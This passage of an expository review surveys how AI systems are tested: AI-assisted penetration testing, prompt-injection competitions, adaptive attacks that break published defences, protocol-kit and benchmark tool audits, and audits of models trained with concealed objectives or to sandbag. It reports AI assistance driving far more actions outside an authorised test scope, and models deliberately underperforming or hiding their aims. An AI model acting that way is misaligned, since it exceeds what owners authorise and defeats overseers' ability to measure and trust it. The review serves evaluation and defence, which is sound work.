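Students may miss flaws that professionals would catch. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's live computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Each tester started with an ordinary student's account and worked for about ten hours.

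The testers found 49 distinct valid flaws in total, and each tester found between 3 and 13. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

A single test would have been enough to show the university that someone with a student account could do serious damage, because each of the ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. But one tester's report would have missed most of the flaws that needed repair. The best tester found about a quarter of the 49 flaws, and the average tester found about one in seven.

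Even 49 is too low, because an AI agent in the same study broke into an old server that none of the ten people had managed to exploit. They gave up when their browsers would not open its management page because the encryption was out of date, while the agent used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. Under the overlap estimate, such a small overlap between testers also suggests that many flaws remain.

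This is a good argument for hiring a second tester who works differently. More hours from the first tester might not help as much. The time people spent actively working didn't correlate with their success, but with only ten people, that is weak evidence.

The study has other limits. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and with that much time, the testers would probably have found more of the same flaws as each other. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder might have had a harder time. The network also had 8,000 machines, so the ten testers could look in different places. Their findings would probably overlap more if they were all attacking one refund assistant.

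### Testers with AI assistance

Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, the agent that broke into the old server, to run several AI agents in parallel. One version came second among the human and AI participants on a score that combined the difficulty and severity of the flaws. It made nine valid findings and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Another version cost $18 an hour, but only 55% of its reports were valid. Both used models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

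In a more recent experiment, reported in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 human testers into 20 pairs by experience and let one member of each pair use a coding agent, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average machines with at least one finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
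| Testers who made findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who went outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 |

AI assistance nearly tripled the number of issues the average tester found. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI, and the unassisted group found 16 issues, including one critical flaw, that the assisted group missed.

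The assisted testers also tended to follow similar lines of attack, since they were all using the same model. Their roughly 306 findings included only 104 distinct ones, while the unassisted group's 112 or so included 62. Some extra repetition is bound to happen when everyone finds more. Still, a company that hires two firms for independent views should probably ask whether both use the same model.

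The actions outside the scope are a serious problem because a penetration test is lawful only within what the owner has authorised. Four people were responsible for 87% of them, but going out of scope was still much more common with AI when Yu and colleagues excluded those four and their partners. The same AI working alone made 22 findings, never got into the internal network, and took 73 actions outside the scope.

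OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) also compares human-guided AI with autonomous agents, and reports that both reduced but did not eliminate the expertise an attack requires. The autonomous agents' activity was often noisy and repetitive. A penetration test can now cover more of a system in a day than it used to, but someone still has to check the findings and keep the agent within scope.

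### Public competitions against AI agents

The targets in all these experiments were conventional systems. The largest samples of attacks on language models come from public competitions in which a company offers prizes to anyone who can make an agent misbehave.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

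Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, which reached it through material such as a web page or a log file. The planted note in the shop's order is an indirect attack, so a tester who only chats with the assistant could badly underestimate the risk.

The overall success rate was 12.7%, though 62,000 out of 1.8 million is about 3.4%. The 12.7% figure divides by the number of sessions, and a participant could presumably make many attempts in one session. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing rates counted in such different ways.

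A successor competition dealt only with indirect attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below 27.1%, but they don't show that agents had become safer, because the task was harder and the rates are per attempt rather than per session.

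Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which gave them an advantage over most real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems right with respect to the attacker's information, but a more skilled or persistent attacker could do better than the average participant.

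Their most interesting result for judging a test's coverage is that, for every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. If participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses, the rise should have slowed. One explanation is that the competition ended long before the weaknesses ran out.

Another explanation is that many of the successful attacks exploited the same weakness. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as new, and some strategies worked in as many as 21 of the 41 scenarios. This probably accounts for a good part of the total. An owner who receives 500 successful attacks on an agent may have 500 weaknesses or only three, and if there are only three, addressing each attack separately would waste time.

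Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a July 2026 benchmark, grew out of a contest between 21 attacking and 20 defending programs, all built around the same small model. In the benchmark, a basic attacker faced a basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never succeeded in three others. A tester could therefore report almost any average success rate, without falsifying results, by choosing which of these scenarios to include.

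### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Competitions are expensive, so developers who propose a defence against prompt injection often test it on a published list of attacks instead. The list is fixed before the test begins, whereas real attackers learn from their failures.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and separate detectors that screen the input. In an adaptive attack, a person or program tries an attack, observes how the defended system responds, then keeps and revises the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

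Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two that rely on extra instructions, a fixed list of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues had cited as a promising way to separate instructions from data, failed in every case tested.

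People were better than an automated search at finding attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants found a successful attack every time. This compared one search method with the combined efforts of many people, so it was not an equal test, but a real product may also face many attackers.

These rates show that someone can break the defences, but they don't measure how often a shop would lose money. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power. Against detectors, their program also had access to the detector's confidence score for each verdict, which a customer writing a delivery note would not have.

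The gap remains when the attacker has far fewer attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents built on seven models, using 1,024 tasks that involve reading web pages. It first tried a fixed injection on each task, then let the attacker revise it, up to a total of 64 attempts. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Tasks on which the fixed attack succeeded | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded within 64 attempts |
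|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The fixed attacks gave a wrong estimate of the risk and a wrong ranking of the models. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but once the attacker could adapt, Kimi K2 was the worst of the seven models and Sonnet 5 was the best.

Part of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one. If the attacker had only repeated the fixed attack, with an independent chance of success each time, the rate could have risen from 0.59% to less than a third for Kimi K2, and to about 27% for GPT-5.5. The measured rates for both models are far higher, so revising the attack clearly helped. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could have produced a rate of up to 73%, so its figures don't show how much of the increase came from revising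 the attack.

The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in the application. For a shop, the first figure is closer to the risk of a misleading summary, and the second is closer to the risk of a wrongful refund.

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's resources. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the injection detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but an adaptive attack that used few resources succeeded 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, with more resources and a different model, had reached 71% against the same detector. The increase from fixed to adaptive attacks can also be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest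 success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, on a small model.

Newer models resist attacks better but are still vulnerable. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget. Readers who saw only the first figure would conclude that about one attack in eight succeeds, but with the full budget about one in three does.

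A list of known attacks is still worth keeping because a team can run the attacks after every change, as it does its contract tests, and a sudden rise in failures shows that something has gone wrong. But, like a contract test, the list checks only what someone has already written down.

### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a way of training models to resist injections and tests it, along with other defences, against a published attack program. The program learns from its successes, but in most of the tests it had none, so it couldn't improve. The researchers wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

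Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defence works when several different attacks fail and there is a reason to expect them to. Progent is a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls through a policy enforced outside the model, much as the refund service enforces the shop's $50 limit. In *AutoDojo*, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adapting the attack helped against all of them except Progent.

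*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reached a similar result with a different attack. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and the adaptive one 2.6%. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand and ran each test only three times, and they call the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive, not conclusive. Still, the result fits how this kind of defence works. Clever wording can change the calls a model makes, but it has no direct effect on a program that checks whether the policy allows them. It could still help an attack succeed if a model writes or updates the policy, as one does in Progent.

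Runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. The share it completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a simulated workplace chat application, and from 56.3% to 28.5% in a simulated office workspace, where none of the attacks had succeeded even without a defence.

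## Contract audits of agent tools, protocols and model services

The shop's refund limit works only if the software that enforces it behaves as documented, and developers usually assume without checking that it does. An agent developer installs a protocol library that other people wrote, connects tools that other people run, and often rents a model from a company that didn't train it. In 2026 several groups of researchers compared such products with their documentation.

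### A number outside its range

Most developers handle MCP messages with an official software development kit (SDK), a library that reads each incoming message, checks it and passes it to their program. The Python and TypeScript SDKs together have more than 97 million downloads a month. If an SDK leaves out a check, every client and server built on it also lacks that check unless its developers add it themselves.

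*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an omission a conformance gap and presents a program of the same name to find these gaps. The MCP standard consists of a JSON schema and a set of prose documents. A kit has a structural gap if it accepts a message that the schema rejects. It has a behavioural gap if it allows valid messages to be used in a way that the prose forbids. For example, a server can ask the user for information through a form or by sending them to a web address. If the client has announced that it supports only forms, the server must not send an address, and the kit should stop it from doing so.

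The `costPriority` field in MCP shows how the structural check works. An MCP server can send a request for the application to run a language model on its behalf, and can attach preferences about which model to use. `costPriority` is a preference from 0 to 1 that expresses how much low cost matters.

1. MCPGuard reads the schema and records that `costPriority` must lie between 0 and 1.
2. It reads the Python kit's definition of the same field, which requires a number but sets no bounds.
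3. The two records don't match, so the field becomes a candidate.
4. MCPGuard uses the kit's real code to build a message in which `costPriority` is 1001. The kit accepts it, which confirms the gap.

The TypeScript kit rejects such a value, so the standard is evidently clear enough to follow.

Rules written in prose are harder to check. MCPGuard collected 485 of them and found related functions in each kit for about 70%. It gave GPT-5.5 one rule at a time with the matching code, asked three times whether the code broke the rule, and kept the case if at least two answers were yes. It then examined the surrounding code and, where possible, ran the forbidden sequence of messages. Only five of 39 behavioural candidates remained after this last step, compared with 27 of 44 structural ones. In one rejected case, the code given to GPT-5.5 did not check that a session had started, but an outer layer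 of the kit did.

| Confirmed gap | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a message without a required field | 1 | 2 |
| Accepts a number outside its range | 3 | 0 |
| Accepts a malformed address (URI) | 3 | 12 |
| Accepts a malformed template for addresses | 2 | 2 |
| Accepts wrongly encoded data | 2 | 0 |
| Breaks a behavioural rule | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed these findings. Two test suites had missed all 32 gaps. Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the MCP project's official conformance suite and every required check in another suite from the company Yaw Labs.

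The two suites test a running server from outside, but they send mostly valid messages, which a server with no checks would also accept. Even when a suite tries an invalid value, that value may never reach the server, because the suite's own client may be built on a kit that blocks it. A useful contract test therefore has to include messages that break the contract and send them through software that doesn't block or correct them.

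### Which gaps an attacker could use

Sun and colleagues also sent malformed values to public MCP servers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. A client describes itself in the handshake that opens a session, and can include URLs for its website and icon. All 32 servers that completed the handshake accepted malformed values in both URL fields.

This is probably less serious than it sounds, since a server may never use the address of a client's icon. But most servers did check an address when they had to act on it. Of the 21 servers that offered a function for fetching a resource, 15 rejected a malformed identifier, five looked for the resource and reported that they couldn't find it, and one accepted the request.

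Of the 27 structural gaps, 21 concern the format of addresses or encoded data. Closing these 21 would prevent some crashes and confusion but few attacks, because a hostile address can be well formed. For example, an address that starts with `javascript:` has valid syntax, but it can run code if a web page turns it into a link without checking it.

The `costPriority` gap doesn't give an attacker much either. The server sets all the preferences, so it could already steer an application toward the cheapest model by setting cost to 1 and the rest to 0. A cost value of 1001 could outweigh the other preferences in a careless application, with much the same result.

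The five behavioural gaps are more worrying, especially the TypeScript kit's failure to enforce an authorisation rule. Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers have fixed the gaps, and they have published no attack that uses any of them. On this evidence, perhaps a handful of the 32 matter much for security.

### Faults that users report

Audits find different faults from those users report. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found the code changes that fixed 221 reported problems in MCP servers, and could classify 197 of them. The largest group, 44 repairs, dealt with getting the server to start in its environment. Another 32 dealt with running a tool, 29 with a tool's schema or its place in the tool list, and 28 with documentation.

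The most common single repair, made 15 times, was correcting the inputs a tool declared. In one case, the schema included a list but didn't define what it could contain. A contract test could catch that error, but it would catch few of the startup problems because it usually runs without the whole system. Some documentation repairs fixed configuration examples, which users copy into their own setup, so a stray comma can stop a server from working.

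Most of these reports describe software that failed to do something. Hardly anyone has a reason to report that a server accepted a malformed address, which is why the gaps in the kits could persist despite so many downloads.

The typical repair was small, with a median of two files and 59 lines. Taraghi and colleagues also built an AI agent to make such repairs and tried it on 60 other bugs. It fixed 34 on the first attempt and 41 within three, while a baseline agent using the same model fixed 18 and 26. But within each attempt, their agent could submit up to eight versions and read the test's error output after each failure, so the result depends on someone having already written a test that checks whether a repair is correct.

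### After the message arrives

A valid message can still lose part of its meaning before it reaches the model. Developers often build agents on a framework, a library that converts tool results into the form the model receives. An MCP result may contain text, a structured object, images or links, and an error flag. The standard recommends repeating structured data as text, but doesn't specify which version a framework should pass to the model.

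Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared results through frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain. For each result, she defined what a program receiving it later would need to know, such as whether the call had failed. For 13 of the 14 results in the main comparison, at least one framework kept this information and another lost it at the same stage. Google's framework kept everything the main tests required. OpenAI's kept the error flag where the application's code could read it, but left it out of the usual message to the model.

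In one of the extra cases, the structured object contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, a program reading the model's version got "allow", but an optional setting changed this to "deny". In LangChain's framework, an optional setting passed on both decisions, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

If the shop's guard program reads the structured object and the model reads the text, a malicious tool might be able to exploit such a difference by giving each a different answer. Patodiya didn't test this attack or how any model responds to the altered results.

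The number of failures also depends on what the receiving program needs. OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks on links, images and similar content, but 18 of those failures disappear if the program treats an empty optional field the same as a missing one. A program can also recover more structured data by searching the text when the separate object is missing, but it then makes more mistakes. Over 96 readings, correct results rose from 49 to 74, wrong values rose from none to five, and cases where the program returned a value that the original didn't contain rose from two to nine.

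Patodiya's cases show that a tool and a framework can each follow the MCP standard and still fail when combined. She designed the cases herself, so they don't measure how often this happens in live systems. A team can test for this by keeping a few sample results and checking, after each upgrade, what the framework passes to the model.

### Tools that report changes they never made

A tool's report can also be false even when it reaches the model intact. False reports can affect research as well as live systems, because researchers usually measure agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with simulated tools and a program that grades each run. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied their effect contracts to 34 tools in four benchmarks. Two of these, τ²-bench and AgentDojo, were also used to test ContrAgent. The others were MedAgentBench, which simulates a clinic's electronic records, and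 MM-ToolSandbox, which covers tasks with images as well as text.

Their checker can recognise six classes of defect:

| Class | What happens | Found in a released benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but makes none of the changes it advertises | Yes |
| Unenforced precondition | A call that breaks a stated condition goes through | Yes |
| Ignored argument | Changing an input makes no difference to the stored data | Yes |
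| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the changes it advertises but not others | Yes |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls leave the system in a forbidden state | No, only as a planted fault |
| Reset leak | Resetting the system doesn't restore its original state | No |

Simulated tools have to leave things out, so Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as a defect only if the agent isn't told about it. For example, when an agent cancels a flight in τ²-bench, the tool doesn't release the seats. The code logs "Seats release not implemented!!!", but the agent never sees the log. The researchers confirmed seven defects in tools and one in how a benchmark grades its tasks.

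`refuel_data`, a phone-company tool in τ²-bench, sold data to a suspended line because someone had disabled its status check. Bellibatlu and colleagues also asked whether this defect could change an agent's score. In 1,135 of the 2,285 telecom tasks, the grader reads data that the defect can affect, so the defect could affect those scores. However, none of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to an inactive line. To see what would happen if an agent did, they took the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool, suspended the line just before the purchase and reactivated it afterwards.

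With the defective tool, the grader gave full marks to all 1,120 altered runs. With the missing check restored, the tool refused the purchase and all 1,120 runs failed. The grader had therefore rewarded a purchase that the company's rules forbid. An agent that noticed the suspension and declined to add the data would presumably have failed as well. Since the researchers constructed every run, the result doesn't show how often real agents make such purchases.

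The clearest case is MedAgentBench. When an agent asks to add something to a patient's record, such as a drug order, the benchmark checks that the request is readable and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but doesn't change the record. This simplification was deliberate and is described in the benchmark's paper, but the agent isn't told about it. An agent that checked the record afterwards would find its order missing and might reasonably place it again.

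The grader searches the conversation for the success message and then examines the request. It doesn't check the record for the order either. Of the 150 tasks that involve a write, it grades 60 from the conversation alone. For the other 90, it also checks some stored data but still relies on the conversation for the write. Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These rates measure how often a model composed the right request, which is a useful skill, but not whether the agent changed a record correctly.

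### What this means for safety scores

AgentDojo is widely used to measure prompt injection, so its defects are directly relevant to safety. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least five of its 25 tools that change something don't match their documentation. One of the five, which edits scheduled payments, can make a payment recurring but can't stop it from recurring, and it reports success either way.

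Suppose an agent follows an injected instruction to stop a customer's monthly rent payment from recurring. The agent makes the call, but the tool doesn't apply the change and the payment continues. A grader that checks only the bank records would count this as a failed attack, although the agent did what the attacker wanted. With a working tool, the customer would have missed a rent payment. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any of the defects changed a particular published score.

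Comparing two defences is more reliable than using either score alone, because both are tested with the same faulty tools. The comparison loses this advantage if one defence leads the agent to use a faulty tool more often. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by grading both the agent's requests and the stored result, and by checking the tools before the agents.

The audit is weaker evidence that the remaining tools are sound. The checker could not test 96 of the 180 clauses in the τ²-bench contracts, because none of its calls reached the relevant state. Bellibatlu and colleagues also planted 51 faults in real tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven caused errors or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault but no test call revealed a difference in behaviour, though some of these faults may have had no effect.

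The checker raised no false alarms in 25 reports on planted faults, but it raised them on two of five harmless cases designed to confuse it. In one, it called a tool to set a booking's number of bags to the number already there. Nothing changed, so the checker reported that the tool had ignored the input.

The checker also found only one problem by itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues had found seven of the eight original problems by reading the source code, and a simple code scan found the other. Running the tools confirmed most of them. The checker's own find came from a later audit of 12 more AgentDojo tools. According to its documentation, a tool for cancelling calendar events removes them from view, but cancelled events still appear in the calendar.

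The researchers chose τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew those benchmarks had defects, so the results don't give a defect rate for benchmarks in general. For AgentDojo, they covered every tool that changes something, and their count of "at least five of 25" is a lower bound.

### One model, many hosts

A model's interface can also differ from its description. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and dozens of companies do. Li, He and colleagues studied these services in late 2025 and found 23 providers offering the same version of DeepSeek's model (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Providers often charged similar prices for a given model but differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some returned the wrong status code or an empty error message, which leaves an agent without the information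 it needs to correct its request.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test how well other hosts of its model handle tool calls, the part of the service that matters most to agents. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures what share of the host's tool calls fit the schema, and uses an F1 score to measure how closely the host's copy matches the original in deciding when to call a tool. Moonshot's service scores only about 84% when compared with itself, because the model's answers vary, so the company accepts any F1 score above 80%.

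These are some of the results for one Kimi K2 model in November 2025:

| Host | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema | Similarity to Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Both measures are necessary because every call from Groq's copy had the right form, but the copy differed too often from the original in when it made calls. These figures are a year old, and the hosts may have fixed their problems since. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, but it has published the test program and half of the requests, so others can check its results.

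A poor score can look like a weakness in the model when the fault is in the software around it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from an open-source project for running language models, describes such a case. In the first test of Kimi K2 on vLLM, only 218 tool calls were valid, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead of calling a tool.
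- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the code for that list ended up in the model's input as text.
- vLLM expected the label on each tool call to have a fixed format, and discarded otherwise valid calls whose labels were slightly different.

After repairs to vLLM and the model's accompanying files, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325, with no change to the model's weights. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM didn't yet support for these calls.

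*Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM*, an October 2026 post by the model host Ubicloud, reports that constrained decoding in vLLM 0.31 brings newer Kimi and DeepSeek models to 100% schema accuracy. Ubicloud's earlier figure for Kimi K2.6 was 92%, according to Blanco (2026) in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*. Hosts should therefore be able to prevent malformed calls.

Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark results users reported came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next token. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the correct settings, then tests tool calls, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers and programming. Moonshot lets hosts test their systems before a model's release and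 plans to keep a public table of results. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a small customer is unlikely to run it often.

### Checking which model answers

A customer can check more cheaply whether a host is running the right model at all. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. Parikh counted the answers of 94 models and scored each model by how well its counts predict a new set of answers.

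Suppose model A said "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in six of eight samples, and model B never did. If the models gave 19 different answers between them, Parikh's formula gives "petrichor" a probability of 0.61 under A and 0.01 under B:

(6 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.61

(0 + 0.1) / (8 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.01

(The 20 is the number of different answers plus one, and the added 0.1 keeps a new answer from ruling out a model.) One such answer makes A 61 times as likely relative to B. The formula combines the evidence from all the questions and, with 40 answers, identifies the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

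Parikh put all 96 of his questions to 96 services offering 13 open models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many hosts. Answers from 92 services matched the advertised model. One host was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and the host's bills matched Gemma's way of dividing text into tokens. Another service's answers matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and the other two mismatches remain unexplained.

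Outright substitution therefore seems rare, but smaller differences are common. Twenty-two of the 96 services, including the four mismatches, answered differently from other hosts of the same model. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 of 15 services had the model reason before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did 38% of the time. Parikh also found 19 services that charged for more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message. They may have been adding hidden instructions or formatting the message differently.

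A company that tests its assistant for prompt injection is also testing the host's settings and hidden text, not only the model. If it lets OpenRouter choose the host, its test requests may go to one configuration and its customers' requests to another. It can avoid this by naming the host in its requests and repeating the identity check before each test (Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20).

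## Experiments with faults planted in models

A company that has checked which model its host is running still doesn't know whether the model itself has a fault. If testers examine the model and report nothing, they may have missed a fault, or there may have been none to find. Researchers can tell these cases apart by deliberately training a fault into a model and giving the model to testers who don't know what the fault is. They can then count how often testers find the fault and how often they miss it.

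### A concealed aim and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even if this made the answer worse for the user. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

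Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, much like a penetration tester attacking the shop's assistant, and did not find it.

Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, because the fourth may have been less lucky. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The data included the documents about reward models, so a team that searched it could read about the errors the model was exploiting, whereas few accidental faults will have such a clear written source.

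### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A human team can't repeat an investigation once it has learned the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models for it to investigate, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only with certain subjects or people. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

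The four versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how hard it is to make the model confess. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from documents that described it. In each pair, one version then received milder training against confessing and the other received stronger training.

The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent had 16 runs at each model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

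| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of another agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many prepared openings that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many prompts that made the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
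| Chat, and many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all use a second model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because it often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The attempt to make models more honest did harm because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

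With some of the tools, the agent found behaviour that it nearly always missed with chat. It discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat, but in 15 of 16 with the prepared openings. When the model that praised Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it exposed this behaviour by inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked it how it treated people from different companies.

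Success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. With models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a real fault would resemble.

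These rates overstate the agent's ability in one respect. The agent knew that someone had planted a behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is a fault at all. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one would presumably find more. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a narrowly trained behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually throughout a model's training.

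The benchmark results complicate the lesson about access from the four human teams. Tools that read or change a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. One explanation is that the teams in the earlier exercise succeeded mainly because of the training data, which this agent didn't have. People may also be better than Haiku 4.5 at interpreting what such tools show.

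Even the best tools in the table need more access to the model than a penetration tester usually gets. Customers can send messages to the shop's assistant, but they can't make the model continue raw text or write the start of its reply. A tester looking for hidden behaviour therefore has to ask for the written scope to include direct access to the model.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model could also hide a skill by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could detect this. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, along with FAR.AI and Anthropic.

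One team trained five models. Two sandbagged, which means they did worse on certain tests on purpose, unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that the missing ability was still there. The other three did not hide their abilities but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. In 160 hours of work, it read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

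The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have gotten by labelling every model a sandbagger.

Reading transcripts failed to expose the sandbaggers because they had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits of the honest models.

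Further training gave the most useful result. Taylor and colleagues trained each sandbagger on a single correct answer to a question from the test, and every one recovered its full performance. The method didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers, because some honest models also improved. But an owner who only wants to know how capable a model is can use the method without determining whether the model was sandbagging.

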